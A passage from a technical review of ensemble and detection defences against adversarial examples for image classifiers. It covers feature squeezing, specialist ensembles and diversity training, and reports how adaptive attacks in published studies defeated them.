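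Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, so that no more than 5% of them exceeded it. They tested up to eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits. None of the attacks took the squeezing into account.

| Dataset | Threshold | Successful attacks detected | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
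| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

The thresholds differ by a factor of about 400 because squeezing affects photographs much more than digits. On CIFAR-10, 2×2 smoothing alone cut clean accuracy from 94.84% to 89.29%. Clean photographs can therefore produce large scores, so the threshold has to be more than half the maximum score of 2. The detector rejects more clean images when the classifier is less accurate. With a classifier that was only 78.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, it rejected 20% of them (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*).

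On CIFAR-10, the detector caught the most advanced attacks of the time more reliably than older, cruder ones. It caught at least 98% of the attacks made with Carlini and Wagner's methods, but only 21% of those made with the one-step fast gradient sign method and 55% of those made with its iterative version. Xu and colleagues suspected that it missed more of the cruder attacks because they change the image more. The advanced attacks make the smallest change that works, which leaves the image just past the decision boundary, where a little smoothing is enough to bring it back.

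### A generalist and its specialists

Abbasi and Gagné began by making 5,000 adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method, 500 from each class, and counting how often each wrong label occurred. Attacked images from any one class were mostly misclassified into a few other classes.

Abbasi and Gagné used these counts to divide the K classes in two, once for each class i. The set Uᵢ holds the classes that i is most often mistaken for under attack, added from most to least frequent until they cover at least 80% of the errors. The set Uᵢ₊ₖ holds the remaining classes, including i itself. They trained one specialist network on each of the 2K sets and a generalist on all the classes, so they called the system "specialists+1". With ten classes it has 21 members.

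Suppose attacks usually turn cats into dogs or frogs. One specialist then learns only dogs and frogs, and another learns the other eight classes, including cats. An alteration that makes the generalist classify a cat as a dog cannot do the same to the second specialist, which has no output for "dog". Abbasi and Gagné therefore expected the votes on an attacked image to be split among different classes.

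Every class belongs to exactly one set in each pair, so K specialists and the generalist can predict it. If all K + 1 vote for the class, the system averages their probabilities and gives a confident answer. If no class gets its full K + 1 votes, the system averages the probabilities of all 2K + 1 members. This average is spread over several classes, and the system rejects the image if the highest probability is below a threshold.

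This reasoning has a gap. To make the system answer "dog", an attacker needs the votes of only the members trained on dogs, so the specialist trained on cats but not dogs doesn't count. The argument shows that the members trained on cats will not all answer "dog", but the rule does not require them to. The defence therefore depends on whether the K + 1 members trained on dogs are hard to fool together.

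### One search against all the members

He and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker who also knows the defence. They sampled 100 test images at random from each dataset, dropped those the classifier got wrong, and attacked the rest. They set no limit on the size of the perturbation. The attack searched for the smallest perturbation that would succeed, and they measured the strength of the defence by the size of the one it found.

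Against a single network F, the attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · J(F(x′), y*),

where y* is the class the attacker wants. The constant c sets the balance between staying close to the original and changing the answer. The penalty J comes from Carlini and Wagner, and Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, give it as

J = max( maxᵢ≠ᵧ* Zᵢ − Zᵧ*, −κ ).

Here Zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, before conversion to probabilities. The inner difference is the highest score among the other classes minus the score for y*. Once y* leads by the margin κ, that network's penalty stops falling.

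For the specialists, He and colleagues summed the penalty over every member that can output the target class:

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σ_{j : y* ∈ Uⱼ} J(Fⱼ(x′), y*).

The sum covers only the K + 1 members whose votes the rule requires. With κ = 0, if the best other class leads the target by 4, 2 and −1 in three members, the penalties are 4, 2 and 0, so the gradient acts only on the first two, which do not yet predict the target. If a later step returns the third member to the correct class, its penalty reappears and the search corrects the step. The sum reaches zero only when the target scores at least as high as every other class in every member, as a unanimity rule requires.

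The search measures each member's resistance directly, so it does not depend on an adversarial example for one member happening to fool the others. It can still fail if no image close to the original satisfies all the terms, in which case it returns a heavily altered image or finds no adversarial example.

Carlini and Wagner had already summed losses in this way against a detector that also checks for agreement. It runs one network many times with random parts switched off (dropout) and rejects an image when the outputs vary too much. Their first attack included the detector's disagreement score in the objective, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. The score is built from probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude and make it hard to optimise. They then fixed several random versions of the network and summed the penalties of all of them, and 98% of attacks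 succeeded. The mean L2 size of the perturbations rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10. These increases made dropout the most effective of the ten defences they attacked, though testing it with only the first attack would have overstated its strength.

### The price of beating feature squeezing

A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient through the reduced-colour copy is zero. He and colleagues therefore followed the gradients from the original and the smoothed copy only. They ran the full detector on the intermediate images and kept those that fooled the classifier with a score below 0.3076, a threshold that had worked well for Xu and colleagues in earlier MNIST experiments. Getting past the reduced-colour member therefore depended on luck, so they restarted the search from several random starting points to improve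 the odds.

It succeeded on every image. The table gives the mean L2 size for each squeezer on its own and for the combined detector.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| 2×2 smoothing | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Colour reduction (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

With the combined detector, the attacker had to change an MNIST image about 3.4 times as much as with no defence, and a CIFAR-10 image about 2.8 times as much. Most of the gain on MNIST came from colour reduction, and adding the smoothed copy and the comparison increased the required change by another 23%.

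On CIFAR-10, the mean score was 0.168 for attacked images and 0.225 for the originals, so predictions agreed more across the copies of an attacked image than across the copies of a clean one. A stricter threshold would probably have made things worse by rejecting clean images before attacked ones.

Oddly, beating the combined detector on CIFAR-10 took a smaller alteration than beating colour reduction alone. An image that beats the combined detector gets nearly the same wrong output on all its copies, including the reduced-colour one, so it also beats colour reduction alone. The 0.945 must therefore overstate the alteration needed to beat colour reduction. The same caution applies to every figure in the table, because each is the size of the smallest alteration that one search found, and a better search could only lower it.

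He and colleagues call all these alterations small. That is fair for CIFAR-10, where an L2 size of 0.601 spread evenly over the image's 3,072 colour values changes each by less than 3 brightness steps. But on MNIST, an L2 size of 4.76 spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each by about 43 steps. Carlini and Wagner judged that people begin to notice something wrong with a digit at an L2 size of 3.81.

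Xu and colleagues made the same objection in the final version of their paper. They ran the attack on a more accurate MNIST classifier with their stricter threshold of 0.0029. It succeeded 68% of the time when any wrong class would do, 44% when the target was the next digit, and 24% when the target was the class with the lowest predicted probability. When they also capped the change to each pixel at 0.3 of the full range, a common limit for MNIST, the rates fell to 1%, 0% and 0%. These last figures probably overstate the strength of the defence, because the attack minimises L2 size, which allows large changes to a few pixels, and a search designed for the cap might do better. The stricter threshold also does not help with photographs. Xu and colleagues did not run the attack on CIFAR-10, where their final threshold of 1.1402 is almost four times as lenient as the one that He and colleagues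 had to beat.

They also tried drawing the 1-bit squeezer's cutoff at random from values around 0.5, which lowered the attack's success rates from 68%, 44% and 24% to 17%, 16% and 8%. An attacker who searched for an image that worked at cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together raised them to 47%, 35% and 29%. This is the joint attack applied to several cutoffs instead of several networks. It needed larger alterations, which made many of the digits hard to recognise.

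Attackers may not need to know about the squeezing to defeat it. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) ran ordinary attacks on the classifier but raised the margin κ, so that the search continued well past the decision boundary. They tested 100 images per dataset against the final detectors, using the thresholds of Xu and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, an attack related to Carlini and Wagner's succeeded 46% of the time at κ = 10, the margin in the original squeezing experiments, 78% at κ = 30 and 100% at κ = 70. The mean L2 size of the perturbation rose from 0.38 to 2.67. The iterative fast gradient sign method reached 100% without changing any pixel value by more than about 18 steps, close to the 16 that transfer benchmarks allow. It also reached 100% on MNIST, but only by changing pixels across almost the whole range from black to white.

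An image that lies deep inside the wrong class stays there when the system simplifies it, so every copy gets the same wrong answer. Feature squeezing was so good at detecting the attacks that made the smallest changes because those changes did not push images that far. Xu and colleagues, who designed the method, remarked that small changes, the usual mark of a good attack, were part of what made squeezing work.

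### The price of beating the specialists

He and colleagues attacked the specialists only on MNIST, because the networks that Abbasi and Gagné described were too inaccurate on CIFAR-10 to be confident even about clean images. They picked a random wrong class for each digit and minimised the summed objective. Every attack succeeded. All the members that could output the target class did so, which gave each image the highest confidence the system can produce.

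The adversarial changes that fooled the ensemble had a mean L2 size of 2.50, which He and colleagues report as 81.2% larger than for a single classifier. This comparison probably overstates the ensemble's benefit. The percentage implies a baseline of 1.38, which matches their figure for attacks that could end in any wrong class, and reaching a randomly chosen class usually takes a larger change. Carlini and Wagner's attacks aimed at chosen classes averaged 2.05 on an undefended MNIST network. The ensemble's 2.50 is 22% higher than that, although the networks were not the same.

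In 33 of the attacks, the random target was a class that attacks commonly confuse with the original digit. These attacks averaged only 1.86. Abbasi and Gagné had built their sets around such pairs, so the specialists should have helped most here. Separating the pairs did not make them harder to attack than the rest, though they may be the easiest to confuse under any system.

Abbasi and Gagné returned to the design three years later with two colleagues (Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues, 2020). *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* keeps the voting rule and argues that the confidence threshold needs no tuning, because 0.5 works for any dataset. If no class gets its full K + 1 votes, the leading class has at most K votes out of 2K + 1. Networks of this kind tend to put almost all their probability on one class, so the average for the leading class is at most about K/(2K +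 1), which is always below one half. With ten classes, this limit is 10/21, or 0.476. The paper states a slightly looser limit, 0.5 + 1/(2M) for M members. When all K + 1 members agree, the system averages only those members, and the result is usually close to 1.

A threshold of 0.5 is therefore roughly a unanimity rule among the members that cover the leading class. It is only approximate because a member that votes for another class may still assign some probability to the leading one.

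In the black-box test, the attacks came from a separate network trained in the ordinary way. The table compares a single network, an ensemble of five ordinary networks, and the specialists, each at its best threshold, against fast gradient sign method attacks. The error on clean images counts wrong answers the system accepted and right answers it rejected.

| System | MNIST: attacks that succeed | MNIST: clean error | CIFAR-10: attacks that succeed | CIFAR-10: clean error |
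|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 48.21% | 0.84% | 59.37% | 12.11% |
| Five ordinary networks | 24.02% | 1.1% | 36.59% | 18.5% |
| Specialists and generalist | 18.58% | 0.73% | 25.66% | 21.25% |

On digits, the specialists let fewer attacks through with no loss on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the system mishandled more than a fifth of clean images, so its clean accuracy was at most 78.75% if rejected wrong answers also count as errors. Most of the protection came from using several networks rather than one. Moving from one network to five ordinary ones reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 by 23 points, and replacing those five with 21 carefully divided ones reduced it by another 11.

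Abbasi et al. also tested white-box attacks, but only the fast gradient sign method and its variants, with two to ten steps. The iterative version succeeded on 34% of CIFAR-10 images against the specialists and 94% against a single network. The lower rate is weak evidence that the specialists would resist a determined attacker, because He et al. had already shown that a more thorough search succeeds every time on MNIST and had warned against relying on this family of attacks.

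In a more telling experiment, Abbasi and colleagues repeated the attack of He and colleagues without using the ensemble's parameters. They trained a second ensemble of 21 networks, attacked it with Carlini and Wagner's method, and tested the first ensemble on 100 of the resulting digits. It rejected 74, and some of the 26 it accepted were so distorted that they could mislead a person. An attacker who knows the design but not the parameters therefore has a much harder task, though how much harder is uncertain because a larger margin can make attacks transfer better. For the dropout detector on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner raised the transfer rate between two separately trained copies from 90% to 98% by allowing 15% larger alterations.

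### Three detectors that nobody designed to work together

In both feature squeezing and the ensemble of specialists, each component is meant to compensate for the others' weaknesses. He et al. also combined three detectors from different research groups, all protecting the same CIFAR-10 classifier. One is a second network that learns to tell clean images from attacked ones. Another learns to do this from the activations of the classifier's inner layers. The third estimates how typical the activations of the classifier's final hidden layer are for the predicted class. The system rejects an image if any of the three detectors flags it.

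For the joint attack, they took the highest of the three detector scores, D(x), which is positive whenever at least one detector flags the image. They then treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class with the score

(D(x) + 1) · maxᵢ Zᵢ.

This class scores higher than the ten real ones exactly when D(x) is positive. An ordinary attack aimed at one of the other nine real classes therefore also has to evade all three detectors. The mean L2 size of the perturbation rose from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with three, which He and colleagues report as a 60% increase. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of 0.18 changes each colour value by less than one brightness step.

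They also attacked each detector separately and counted how often the results fooled the others.

| Attack built against | Fools the image detector | Fools the inner-layer detector | Fools the typicality detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Typicality detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

An attack on the inner-layer detector also fools the typicality detector on 92% of images and the third detector on 51%. These two groups must share at least 43% of all the images, so an attacker who targeted only the inner-layer detector would get past all three on 43% to 51% of images. He and colleagues suggest that this transfer is why combining the detectors adds so little, but that may be only part of the explanation. The typicality detector, which almost every attack fools, hardly works on CIFAR-10 even alone. Carlini and Wagner found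 that it rated the attacked image as more typical than the original 80% of the time. Attacks transferred between the other two detectors only about half the time, so combining those two would have stopped many transferred attacks, but it did not stop an attack designed to fool all the detectors at once.

### A higher price, and who has to pay it

In each of these cases, requiring agreement made the attacker change the image more, by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.4, but none of the defences stopped the attack. Whether requiring a larger change protects anything depends on how much an attacker may alter the image. A person looking at a digit may notice a change of size 4.76, but a CIFAR-10 image altered by 0.601 looks the same as before, so the defender gains almost nothing there.

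The experiments are small, with at most 100 images per dataset, ten classes, and pictures no larger than 32 by 32 pixels. MNIST in particular makes defences look good, because its digits are nearly black and white and have large areas of a single shade, which squeezing does not change. The typicality detector raised the size of the perturbation needed for an attack on MNIST from 2.05 to 3.81, but was useless on CIFAR-10. The defences are unlikely to have worked better on larger photographs, because classifiers for those are, if anything, easier to attack.

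White-box access matters more, because the joint objective needs the scores and gradients of nearly every member. Attacks made on one ensemble succeeded only 26% of the time against another trained separately, which shows how much an attacker can lose without that access. Secrecy protected feature squeezing less, since Sharma and Chen's attacks used only the classifier. The failure of these designs shows that members can each catch different attacks and still all accept the same altered image, but it does not prove that every ensemble must fail.

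An evaluation that doesn't limit the size of the alterations can make a defence look weaker than it is. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues attacked a classifier that combines its own intermediate outputs at several noisy resolutions. The classifier is related to feature squeezing but cannot reject an input. An early version of their report put its accuracy under attack near zero, but a bug had let the alterations go far beyond the limit of 8 steps per pixel value, by a factor of up to 20 according to *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025). With the limit enforced, Zhang and colleagues still cut accuracy under attack to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, compared with the 62% and 48% that the classifier's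 designers had reported.

Researchers still use feature squeezing for comparison, though few would now rely on it. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, group it with detectors that adaptive attackers routinely bypass. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that answer questions about pictures, and scores each picture by how much squeezing changes the marks given to the model's answers. That version works only in the laboratory, because it requires the correct answers.

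## Training the members to fail differently

Abbasi and Gagné's specialists differed because each had learned a different set of classes. Another approach gives every member the same task and penalises members during training for behaving too much alike. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart, 2017) used such a penalty in a system that rejects inputs. Most later methods average the members' outputs instead, and an attacker can shift an average without making all the members agree.

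### Agreement on clean images, disagreement on noise

Bagnall and colleagues trained five networks together to classify clean images correctly and to disagree about images with random noise. The training minimises

J = Jₑ + λJₐ.

Jₑ is the ordinary classification loss on clean images, −ln of the probability that a member gives to the correct class, averaged over the members. Jₐ measures agreement on a noisy copy of each image, in which each pixel value has moved by a random amount between −η and η. It is the dot product of two members' probability vectors, averaged over all ten pairs. If two members output (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), their dot product is 0.56 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.59. If the second member's output changes to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the dot product falls to 0.17. The constant λ weights disagreement on the noisy copies against accuracy on clean images.

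Jₐ ignores the correct class, so it penalises members even when they agree on the right answer. They usually do, because a little noise rarely changes a network's answer. Bagnall and colleagues accepted this because they wanted members to react differently to anything outside the training data, which should give them different decision boundaries.

### Adding up ranks

To decide whether to answer, each member ranks the classes, giving 0 to the most likely, 1 to the next and so on. The system adds up the ranks for each class and takes the lowest total as its measure of disagreement. It rejects the image if that total is above a threshold τ. Here is an example with three classes:

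| Member | Cat | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The lowest total is 3. Bagnall and colleagues set τ = 2 on MNIST and τ = 5 on CIFAR-10, so the system would reject this image at the MNIST threshold and accept it at the CIFAR-10 threshold. When the system accepts an image, it outputs the class with the highest summed probability.

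The system requires unanimity only when τ = 0. With τ = 2, at least three of the five members must rank the same class first. With τ = 5, the system can accept an image even if no member ranks the lowest-scoring class first, provided all five rank it second. It can also reject an image for which four members rank the same class first, if the fifth ranks that class seventh or lower.

On clean images, the false rejection rate was 0.9% on MNIST and 4.6% on CIFAR-10. With rejections counted as errors, clean accuracy was about 98% and 80%. Harmless random noise, weaker than the noise used in training, raised the false rejection rate to 30.4% and 39.2%. Without any rejections, the networks classified 97.3% and 76.9% of these noisy images correctly. The training had made the members disagree on noisy images, so a system with a slightly noisy camera would needlessly discard about a third of its input.

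### Attacks on the noise-trained ensemble

Bagnall and colleagues reported how many attacked images the system rejected and how accurate it was on the rest. Together, these give the attack success rate. The table covers white-box attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Rejected | Wrong answer given | Right answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Its iterative version | 48.8% | 50% | 1% |
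| DeepFool (seeks the nearest decision boundary) | 42.6% | 35% | 22% |
| Carlini and Wagner's | 68.1% | 30% | 2% |
| Iterative, on both loss terms, λ = 1 | 7.9% | 37% | 55% |
| Iterative, on both loss terms, λ = 0.27 | 27.1% | 49% | 23% |

The attacks in the last two rows were designed with the defence in mind. They raised Jₑ, to cause errors, and Jₐ, to keep the members in agreement. With λ = 0.27, the ensemble classified only 26.4% of the images correctly, ignoring rejections, and rejected 27.1%. This attack caused the system to give a wrong answer no more often than the plain iterative attack did, although Bagnall and colleagues considered it more successful. Adding Jₐ reduced errors as well as rejections, probably because Jₐ rewards agreement on any class and the members start out agreeing on the right one, so it pulls the image back towards where it began.

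The joint attack of He and colleagues avoids this conflict by targeting one wrong class and adding a penalty for each member that doesn't choose it. Bagnall and colleagues came closest to testing this when they applied Carlini and Wagner's attack to the sum of the members' raw scores. In that sum, very high scores from two or three members can make up for the others, so the search is under less pressure to fool every member. The 68.1% detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how the ensemble would do against a joint attack.

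An attack designed without regard to the defence worked better when it was set to produce high-confidence errors. With the margin κ set to 250, the system rejected only 7.0% of the images and classified 9.6% correctly, so it gave a wrong answer on at least 83%. The perturbations had a mean L2 size of 3.3, which Bagnall and colleagues considered very high. Sharma and Chen used the same approach to beat feature squeezing.

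### Different second choices

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained members to differ in the probabilities they give to wrong classes, so every member can still give the right answer on clean images. On a clean picture of a dog, one member might give 0.7 to "dog" and 0.1 each to "car", "frog" and "ship", while another also gives 0.7 to "dog" but splits the remaining 0.3 among "plane", "truck" and "cat". An alteration that pushes the first member towards "frog" should then be less likely to push the second one there.

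Their method is called adaptive diversity promoting, or ADP. Take each member's probabilities for the wrong classes and scale them to a vector uᵢ of length 1. The diversity is the determinant of the table of dot products between these vectors. For two members it is

ED = 1 − (u₁·u₂)²,

which is 0 if the members spread their spare probability in the same proportions and 1 if they give it to entirely different classes. Training rewards a high log ED and also a high entropy of the averaged prediction, meaning that the average is spread over many classes. Pang and colleagues proved that the diversity term does nothing without the entropy term, because the best solution would give the correct class a probability of 1 and leave nothing to spread. With both terms, three members and ten classes, the best solution divides the nine wrong classes into three groups and gives each member its own group.

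Three networks trained this way classified 93.44% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.22% for three ordinary ones. Under projected gradient descent (PGD), the iterative attack started from a random point within the limit, their accuracy was 48.4%, compared with 23.4% for the ordinary networks. The L-infinity limit was 0.01 of the full range, or about 2.5 brightness steps.

This system averages its members' outputs and always gives an answer. Pang and colleagues also tried using the diversity ED to reject inputs, and found that it separated clean images from strongly attacked ones. But they tested only standard attacks, which were not designed to keep ED at a normal level.

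### The adaptive attack on ADP

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen published defences, including ADP. They found two of ADP's results odd. At a limit of 0.02, ADP appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained model (30.4% versus 27.8%). PGD, which uses a random start, also did worse than the same attack started from the original image, although a random start usually helps.

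They suspected that the attacks had stopped too early. Pang and colleagues had used ten steps, each a tenth of the limit, so a search that changed direction even once would end short of the edge. Tramèr and colleagues took the published networks and improved the attack one change at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| As published | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
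| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several attempts with the second attack | 0% |

The second attack starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already gets wrong, and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. The attacks needed no special objective, because an average of three networks is a single function with an ordinary gradient, and a standard attack on it takes every member into account. Pang and colleagues had tested the ensemble against a short search, and a longer one removed all the apparent robustness.

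### Training on the other members' weaknesses

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, trained the members on one another's non-robust features, the patterns that a tiny alteration can fake. Given training images of a ship and a dog, for example, the method searches for a slightly altered ship image that produces almost the same activations as the dog in one layer of member A, so A's later layers receive almost the same input for both. A person still sees a ship, and the other members learn to label the image "ship". Each member takes a turn as A, and the method picks a layer at random for each pass through the data.

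Adversarial training trains a model on attacks against itself, which forces it to stop using non-robust features. In DVERGE, each member trains only on attacks against the others, so it can keep its own weaknesses as long as the others do not share them, which lets clean accuracy stay high.

Yang and colleagues measured transfer between the members of three-model ensembles on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a perturbation limit of 0.03, or about 8 brightness steps. They counted an attack as transferring if it caused any wrong answer. Between DVERGE members, 3% to 6% of attacks transferred, compared with 60% to 70% between ADP members. They also tested GAL, a method from *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) that penalises members whose loss gradients point in similar directions. More than 80% of attacks still transferred between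 one pair of GAL members.

The next table gives the accuracy of ensembles that average the outputs of their three members. The black-box attacks came from ordinary ensembles that the attacker had trained.

| Training | Clean images | Black-box, limit 0.03 | White-box, limit 0.01 | White-box, limit 0.03 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 1 hour |
| ADP | 92.8% | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 2 hours |
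| GAL | 88.3% | 39.8% | 9.3% | 0% | 7.5 hours |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 37.4% | 2.2% | 10.5 hours |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 48.2% | 11.5 hours |

DVERGE protects against an attacker who has only a substitute model, but the protection shrinks if the attacker also trains the substitute with DVERGE. Black-box accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.03 then falls from 51.0% to 23.8%. At the same limit, at most 6% of attacks transferred from one member to another, yet a white-box attack on the members' averaged output left only 2.2% of images correctly classified. Larger ensembles did somewhat better, and one with eight members still classified 10.7% correctly.

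Transfer can also be low on average but high between two members. Yang and colleagues trained five members with larger alterations, which lowered transfer between most of them. Yet 79% of the attacks on the second member fooled the fourth, and 48% transferred the other way. They had no explanation for this. In a system that requires three matching votes out of five, an attack on one member of such a pair could produce two of the three votes.

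### Gradients at right angles

GAL follows from the formula of Demontis and colleagues, in which a small step along one model's gradient has no effect on another model if θ, the angle between their gradients, is a right angle. In *TRS*, Zhuolin Yang, Linyi Li and colleagues (2021) proved that a right angle is not enough to keep transfer low, because gradients can change direction between the original image and the altered one. A model's smoothness limits how fast its gradient can change. A model is β-smooth if moving the input by a distance d changes the loss gradient by at most βd, so a smaller β means a smoother model.

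Their upper bound concerns two models F and G, a wrong class t, and any alteration of L2 size at most ε. The probability that both models classify a clean image correctly and then both answer t is at most

(ξ_F + ξ_G) / D, where D = ℓ_min − εB·(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²,

provided D is positive. Here ξ is a model's average loss on clean images, ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either model gives to class t on a clean image, B is the greatest length of any gradient, and S is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients.

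The argument has three steps:

1. No alteration can line up perfectly with two different gradients. The best compromise points halfway between them, at an angle of θ/2 to each, and cos(θ/2) = √((1 + S)/2). For at least one model, then, the alteration lowers the loss of class t by at most εB·√((1 + S)/2), plus βε²/2 for the change in the gradient along the way.
2. The same alteration raises that model's loss for the correct class by at most εB + βε²/2. If the model now prefers t, its loss on the clean image must already have been at least D.
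3. A model with average loss ξ can have a loss of D or more on at most a fraction ξ/D of images. Adding the fractions for the two models gives the bound.

Suppose, for illustration, that ξ_F + ξ_G = 0.2, ℓ_min = 4, ε = 0.5 and B = 2. For smooth models with β = 2, the bound is 13% if the gradients are parallel (S = 1) and 11% if they are at right angles (S = 0). For rougher models with β = 6, the corresponding bounds are 40% and 25%. The rougher models with gradients at right angles therefore have a worse guarantee than the smooth models with parallel gradients. On real networks, the bound probably gives no useful percentage, because B, β and S are worst cases over all inputs and could easily make D negative.

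The TRS training method therefore uses two penalties. The first is the absolute value of the cosine between the members' gradients. GAL uses the cosine itself, which is lowest when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, and the TRS researchers worried that such members would contradict each other. The second penalty is a practical substitute for β: the length of the gradients at the point in a small neighbourhood of each image where they are longest.

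Under a 50-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 0.01, the TRS ensemble kept 50.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 37.1% for DVERGE, 9.0% for ADP and 8.3% for GAL. When trained with the cosine penalty alone, it kept 0.0%. At a limit of 0.02, the full method's accuracy fell to 15.1%.

Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *'What's in the box?!'*, also found that separating the gradients was not enough. They trained sets of models to distribute to different users, so that an attack on one user's copy would not work on another's. Three models trained only for different gradient directions kept 21% accuracy on attacks against one another. Accuracy rose to 96.2% when training also penalised any increase in one model's loss after a step along another's gradient.

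### Recent methods

Most recent ensembles combine diversity with adversarial training, which none of the training penalties described so far can replace. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, compared several methods on CIFAR-10, using three adversarially trained members with averaged outputs and a perturbation limit of 0.031. Their own method, CEAT, trains each member with more weight on the images where the other two disagree. If the other two assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct class, an amplification setting of 5 multiplies part of the third member's loss by e^(5 × 0.6), or about 20.

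| Method | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 79.64% | 42.56% | 34.70% |
| ADP | 84.19% | 45.98% | 36.05% |
| TRS | 80.38% | 45.74% | 39.06% |
| DVERGE | 85.38% | 48.72% | 44.27% |
| LAFED (separates internal features) | 86.94% | 49.24% | 46.04% |
| FASTEN (reuses knowledge from earlier in training) | 81.21% | 51.44% | 47.71% |
| CEAT, set for robustness | 85.74% | 59.25% | 51.75% |

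AutoAttack is a standard combination of several attacks, and its figures are the most trustworthy. Adversarial training accounts for most of the robustness here, and possibly nearly all of it. ADP alone fell to 0% at a third of this limit. When Li and colleagues removed every CEAT term and trained each member on attacks against the whole ensemble, the ensemble kept 56.36% under PGD, more than any of the six older methods. The older methods used other training settings, so the comparison is not perfectly fair, but it gives little reason to think their diversity penalties helped.

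The choice of penalty may matter little too. *Two is Better than One* (2025), which builds compact ensembles for devices with little memory, tested four penalties, including ADP, GAL and DVERGE. With ResNet-18 members, the results differed by less than two percentage points on every accuracy measure. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) says that most ensemble methods of this kind either take a lot of computation to train or reduce accuracy. It proposes LOTOS, which needs less computation, lowers transfer and improves robustness to black-box attacks.

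Other researchers have changed the members' inputs or how the system combines their outputs. *AdROD* (2026) protects the object detectors of self-driving cars by using one random vector to set both a member's weights and a transformation of its input. Adding the transformation cut attack success by 26.3 percentage points on average compared with varying the weights alone. *CEAR* (2026) replaces the plain average with either fixed weights or a geometric median, which a single extreme member cannot pull far. Of all these designs, only the noise-trained ensemble of Bagnall and colleagues was built to reject inputs, though ADP's diversity score can also be used to do so.

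### Low transfer and a unanimity rule

Low transfer does restrict an attacker who has access only to member A. An attack on A produces a unanimous wrong answer only if it also fools every other member, so this can happen no more often than such attacks fool the most resistant of the others. One vulnerable pair among five members therefore does little harm if another member resists.

A joint attack on every member is not subject to that limit. If the gradients of m members are at right angles and scaled to the same length, a step along their sum does 1/√m of the full white-box damage to each member, or 58% for three members and 50% for four. To first order, then, an attacker who can make an alteration twice as large can do full damage to four members whose pairwise transfer is zero.

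Abdelnabi and Fritz tested this on four models at a limit of 0.031. When they attacked one model, the other three still classified 89% to 96% of the altered images correctly. When they attacked all four together at the same limit, every model's accuracy fell to 0.1% or less.

Even this result does not quite show that a unanimity rule would fail, because the attack was untargeted and the four models may have given different wrong answers. Abdelnabi and Fritz did not report a test aimed at making all four give the same wrong answer.

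The white-box results for averaged ensembles are even less conclusive, because the attack that reduced ADP's accuracy to 0% only had to change the average prediction. Suppose two members give "cat" 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, and a third gives "cat" 0.01 and "dog" 0.98. The average favours "dog", at 0.59 to 0.34, although two of the three members chose "cat". A majority vote would answer "cat", and a unanimity rule would reject the image.

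Majority votes have done no better so far. Tramèr and colleagues attacked EMPIR, which takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers at different precisions. Its design is much like that of the speech detector of Pizarro and colleagues. The attack targeted the average of the three outputs rather than the vote, but it reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

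They also broke an ensemble in which each network answers a different yes-or-no question about the image, and the system picks the class whose expected answers are closest. Its accuracy fell from a reported 57% to under 5%. They left open, as an exercise for readers, whether the ensemble would be more robust if it picked a class only when every network gave the answer expected for that class.

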